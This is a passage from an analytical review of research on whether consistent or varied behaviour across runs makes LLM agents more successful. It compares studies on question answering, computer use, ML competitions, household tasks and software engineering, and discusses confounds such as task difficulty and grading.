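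In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two different passages. The agents had tools to search for titles, fetch a passage and submit an answer. Four models each answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. For each model and question, Mehta counted the different action sequences among the ten runs, and called the question consistent for that model if there were at most two and inconsistent if there were at least four.

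| Model | Accuracy, consistent | Accuracy, inconsistent | Gap (points) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 | 0.61 |

The effect size is the rank-biserial correlation. For one consistent and one inconsistent question picked at random, it is the chance that the consistent question has the higher accuracy, minus the chance that the inconsistent one does.

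Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a similar link for office tasks, such as looking up a contact and sending a message. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Yagubyan measured how similar the order of tools was between runs, using edit distance, and separately how similar the arguments were. If F and G are the sets of argument values in two calls at the same step, their similarity is

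$$\frac{|F \cap G|}{|F \cup G|}$$

Two calls that create a calendar event with the same title, date and start time but different durations share three of five distinct values, so they score 0.6.

The average similarity was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments, so the agents mostly used tools in a stable order but varied the arguments more. Where tool-order similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was lower, a difference of 0.81 standard deviations. The correlation with correctness was 0.32 for tool order and 0.12 for arguments, and only the first was statistically significant.

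The data are too few to support Yagubyan's conclusion that variation in arguments is harmless. Judging from the p-values, the correlations are based on about 75 combinations of model and task. The 95% interval for the argument correlation would then run from about −0.1 to 0.34, which includes the correlation for tool order. Part of the link between tool order and correctness also comes from the scoring. A run counted as correct only if the agent had called every required tool, so an agent that sometimes skips one will have both a less consistent order and more failures.

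### Hard tasks can cause both

Task difficulty can distort comparisons between strategies, and it may also make consistency correlate with success. A hard question may take several searches, which the agent can arrange in many ways. The agent may often fail whichever way it chooses, so making it use one sequence would not help. Failure can also cause variation directly, because an agent whose first search finds nothing has to try something else.

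Mehta's data fit this explanation. Questions that took more steps had more distinct sequences, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.74. To allow for difficulty, Mehta divided the questions into three bands by the average accuracy of all four models on each question. The table shows the gap between consistent and inconsistent questions within each band. The last column combines the bands using the weights given earlier for comparing strategies within tasks.

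| Model | Easy (132) | Medium (32) | Hard (36) | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 | 14.8 |

Comparing questions of similar difficulty removes more than half of the gap for every model, and all of it for Claude. Some of the negative figures come from poor grading. When a model answered a hard question consistently but was marked wrong, about 30% of the answers were right but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". With a grader that allows for partial overlap in wording, all four gaps on hard questions are positive. Using those figures for the hard questions, the combined gaps are 5 to 19 points.

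The remaining gap could still be due to difficulty, because each band is broad and a question that is easy on average may be hard for a particular model. But the difficulty rating includes the model's own accuracy, so adjusting for it may hide part of a real effect. Mehta accepts that observational data cannot establish the cause.

In the same paper, Mehta tested this more directly by running 20 questions at several temperatures, five times each. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the average number of sequences from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini, while accuracy stayed at 85% for Claude and 75% for Gemini. Llama also became more consistent without becoming more accurate, though GPT-4o, an older model tested separately, gained 9 points in accuracy. Twenty questions are too few to rule out an effect of several points, but Claude and Gemini showed no sign of the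 26-point and 45-point gaps in the main comparison.

Disagreement between runs can still be a useful warning, whatever causes it. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed on it, accuracy rose to 87–88% for three of the models, but 38% to 46% of questions went unanswered. Gemini gained only about one point. This filter compares answers, though, so it shows little about behaviour. Agreement between the agents' second actions predicted correctness little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60.

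An evaluator has to change the agent to find out whether varied behaviour helps or harms it. Each run follows one strategy, so an evaluator can compare two strategies by comparing different runs of the same task. But consistency is a property of a whole set of runs, so comparing individual runs cannot show its effect.

### Fixed plans for computer-use agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested several interventions on the OSWorld desktop tasks, running each task three times. For three small models, they set the temperature to zero and kept server load from affecting the arithmetic. They then had the agent write one plan and follow it in every run. For three larger models, they drew a plan from what had worked and what had gone wrong in earlier runs.

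| Intervention | Model | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% to 29.3% | 22.2% to 16.6% |
| Temperature 0 | OpenCUA | 22.6% to 25.9% | 12.5% to 18.0% |
| Temperature 0 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% to 29.0% | 15.2% to 20.5% |
| Temperature 0 and one plan | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% to 31.3% | 22.2% to 21.9% |
| Temperature 0 and one plan | OpenCUA | 22.6% to 26.2% | 12.5% to 18.8% |
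| Temperature 0 and one plan | UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% to 26.4% | 15.2% to 16.9% |
| Plan from earlier runs | GPT-5 | 68.1% to 71.0% | 57.6% to 61.8% |
| Plan from earlier runs | Kimi K2.5 | 55.5% to 56.7% | 38.2% to 43.5% |
| Plan from earlier runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% to 71.3% | 67.3% to 63.2% |

Of the three small models, removing randomness helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but hurt Qwen. Adding a fixed plan at temperature zero reversed part of Qwen's loss, made almost no difference to OpenCUA and removed most of UI-TARS's gain. If varied plans were a major cause of failure, fixing the plan should have helped more. If the fixed plan is a bad one, though, every run follows it.

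Plans from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. A second round of refinement brought GPT-5's pass@1 to 72.5% and returned Claude's almost to its starting point. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that Claude's plans were based on incomplete feedback, because Claude often works through code and their software for summarising runs struggled to detect the code's effects. They conclude that variation in strategy is a major cause of unreliability. But the plans gave the agents new information as well as making them more uniform, because the researchers used the true scores to tell good runs from bad ones. The gains may come only from that information.

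Kimi's results come closest to a pure gain in consistency. Its average success rate rose by only 1.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 5.3 points, so its successes became more concentrated on the same tasks.

Clearer instructions had a larger effect on GPT-5 than plans did. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the grader would check, GPT-5's pass@1 rose from 57.6% to 68.1% and its pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of its inconsistency therefore came from how the tasks were worded. A vague instruction has several reasonable readings, and an agent that picks a different one each time will sometimes pick one the grader rejects.

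### Fewer ideas for research agents

Variety looks much better in a study of agents that build machine-learning models. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) used MLE-bench, a set of 75 competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its model would have ranked high enough among the human entries. Each agent drafts up to five initial ideas, then debugs and improves them over 24 hours. The researchers recorded which type of model each initial idea involved, such as a decision tree or a neural network for images, and measured the variety of these types with Shannon entropy.

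Across 11,000 runs, agents with more varied ideas won more medals. This correlation has the opposite sign to Mehta's but a similar weakness. The stronger language models proposed an average of 3.5 types of model in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the weaker ones, so general ability could explain both the variety and the medals.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment with the model DeepSeek R1 in two harnesses, on 22 of the tasks with ten runs each. The usual instructions ask for varied ideas, show the agent its earlier drafts so it can avoid repeating them, and request a simple idea first and advanced ones last. The altered instructions dropped the requests for variety and rising complexity, and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. Variety fell as intended, with the share of tasks that had at most two types of model in the five drafts rising from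 about 40% to 70%. The share of runs that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one harness and 8.4 in the other.

About half of that drop came from two tasks on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use a language model called T5, failed to make it work and ran out of time. The agents with varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to try and succeeded with one of those.

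The other half is harder to interpret, because the altered instructions also removed the request for advanced ideas. Audran-Reiss and colleagues also report that agents won more medals when they spent longer on each working solution, which they take as a sign that complex solutions do better. The agents may therefore have lost some of the medals because their ideas were simpler, rather than because their ideas were similar. The researchers acknowledge that changing a prompt can have side effects, and propose using one model to produce the ideas and another to implement them.

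### Training an agent to take different routes

*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, the source of the earlier spray-bottle example, builds variety into the training. In the standard method, a model attempts a task several times, and training reinforces what it did in the runs that scored above the group's average. The new method also gives each run a credit for differing from the others. If z_i records which locations the agent visited in run i of G, and d is a distance, the credit is

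$$c_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(z_i, z_j)$$

Suppose seven of eight runs take the same route and the eighth takes a route at a distance of 1 from it. The unusual run gets a credit of 1, and the others get 1/7 each. A shared bonus for the whole group would have no effect, because the method subtracts the group's average. The credit does not depend on whether the run succeeded, so giving it too much weight could reinforce unusual failures.

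On the ALFWorld household tasks, raising the weight of this credit from 0 to 0.5 increased the diversity of routes by 58% and lowered success from 91.6% to 90.0%. Success fell further, to 86.8%, when the credit rewarded different kinds of action instead of different locations, at a weight of 0.3.

The researchers then tested the two agents on tasks they had confirmed could be solved in more than one way. In one version, the user named locations the agent must avoid. In another, locations the agent would normally use became unavailable.

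| Condition | Ordinary training | Training for varied routes |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 99.17% | 97.50% |
| User forbids some locations | 77.08% | 85.42% |
| Some locations unavailable | 77.92% | 85.42% |

All six percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 240. If there were 240 independent runs in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one under user constraints about one time in fifty. Runs of the same task are probably not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

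Varied routes lowered the score by 1.7 points when there were no obstacles and raised it by 8.3 points when the user ruled out some locations. On tasks like these, the agent with varied routes would do better overall if users imposed such a constraint on more than about one task in six. All the tasks had a known alternative solution, which favours variety, so the benefit could be smaller on tasks that can be done only one way.

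### More randomness, more success

Bjarnason and colleagues found that the effect of temperature differed between models. In the nano-agent harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. In R2E-Gym, it solved 34.4% at 1.0 and 19.2% at zero. Devstral-2's score hardly changed in nano-agent, where it solved 63.5% of tasks at a temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero.

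The two comparisons are unequal because Devstral-2's recommended temperature was already close to zero. The model might have changed more if the researchers had also tested it at 1.0.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration improves DeepSWE-preview's ability to solve problems. The 11-point difference is far too large to be noise, but it measures the average success of single runs. Spreading runs over several strategies cannot raise that average unless the added strategies work better than the usual one. The gain must come from what happens within a run. An agent that always takes its most likely next step may get stuck repeating a failed command, and some randomness may let it escape. Testing this would require counting such loops in the trajectories at both temperatures.

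### Consistent within a task, inconsistent across tasks

An agent might always search before editing on one task and always edit straight away on another. Most measures of consistency compare only runs of the same task, so they would not distinguish this agent, whose behaviour varies between tasks, from one that always searches first.

In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) compared both kinds of consistency in 9,191 runs of software tasks by six older agents. They described each run by 12 features, such as its length and how often the agent edited files or met errors, and trained a program to predict success from these features. For each run, they calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. They then scored how similar these contributions were between runs, with 1 meaning that the contributions were in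 the same proportions.

| Agent | Across all runs | Within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 405B | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 70B | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Llama 8B | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The sixth agent, GPT-4o, had only four tasks with enough repeated runs. The Llama agents behaved fairly similarly when they repeated a task, but their runs of different tasks had little in common. Banerjee and Raichura describe them as lacking a stable strategy from task to task.

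Different tasks often call for different behaviour, so variation across tasks may not be the weakness that description implies. An agent that reads more files when a bug spans several of them is adapting to the task. To tell adaptation from a lack of strategy, an evaluator would have to check whether the agent's changes in behaviour suit the tasks.

The measure also contains outcome leakage, because its lists show how each feature relates to success. Two runs can count as alike because both lose points for excessive length, even if the agents did different things. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54 across tasks, and the Claude agents no longer stood out from the Llama ones. The Llama agents also shared a harness, which could explain part of the difference. The distinction between the two kinds of consistency is sound,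 but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure used.

### When variety is likely to pay

No study here compares these conditions using the same agents and the same measure of variety, so any rule about when variety helps is an inference from separate experiments.

Whether varied behaviour goes with success or failure probably depends most on the number of attempts. Suppose an agent knows two methods, each of which always works on a different half of the tasks and never on the other. If it keeps to one method, it always solves the same half. If it picks a method at random in each run, it has an even chance on every task. Its pass@1 is 50% either way, but over five runs the varied agent solves 97% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and only 3% every time (pass^5), while the consistent agent stays at 50% on both measures. DeepSWE-preview shows a milder form of this pattern in R2E-Gym,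 with a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Those figures do not establish that its strategies varied, since outcome noise alone would also separate the three.

The advantage of varied behaviour depends on having a way to recognise a good result. In Mehta's study, taking the most common answer from three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points, because an agent that misunderstands a question often gives the same wrong answer again. The computer-use agents of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gained 3 to 12 points when they could retry up to five times, using the benchmark's own grader to detect failures. The research agents on MLE-bench benefit similarly within a single run, because they can test several ideas and develop the best.

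Variety probably helps more on open-ended tasks than on narrow ones. A machine-learning competition has many workable approaches, and nobody knows in advance which will do best or which the agent can implement. There is only one sensible way to handle a request to email a contact, so an agent that departs from it is more likely to be making a mistake. Yagubyan found that requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" led to more varied behaviour than precise requests did (argument similarity of 0.52 compared with 0.72). The scoring accepted several strategies for these requests, so the extra variation does not by itself indicate failure.

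The experiment with forbidden locations suggests that knowing more than one route also helps an agent when conditions change. The agent may not need to vary its behaviour every day, since it could follow its usual route when that is open and take another when it is blocked. This would also suit an auditor. The household experiment did not test such a policy, because its training rewarded variety even when nothing was in the way.

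Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that removing randomness makes computer-use agents worse at adapting to small changes on the screen. Cosmetic changes lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. But they tested these changes only on agents with ordinary sampling, so they haven't shown that agents without randomness would have done worse.
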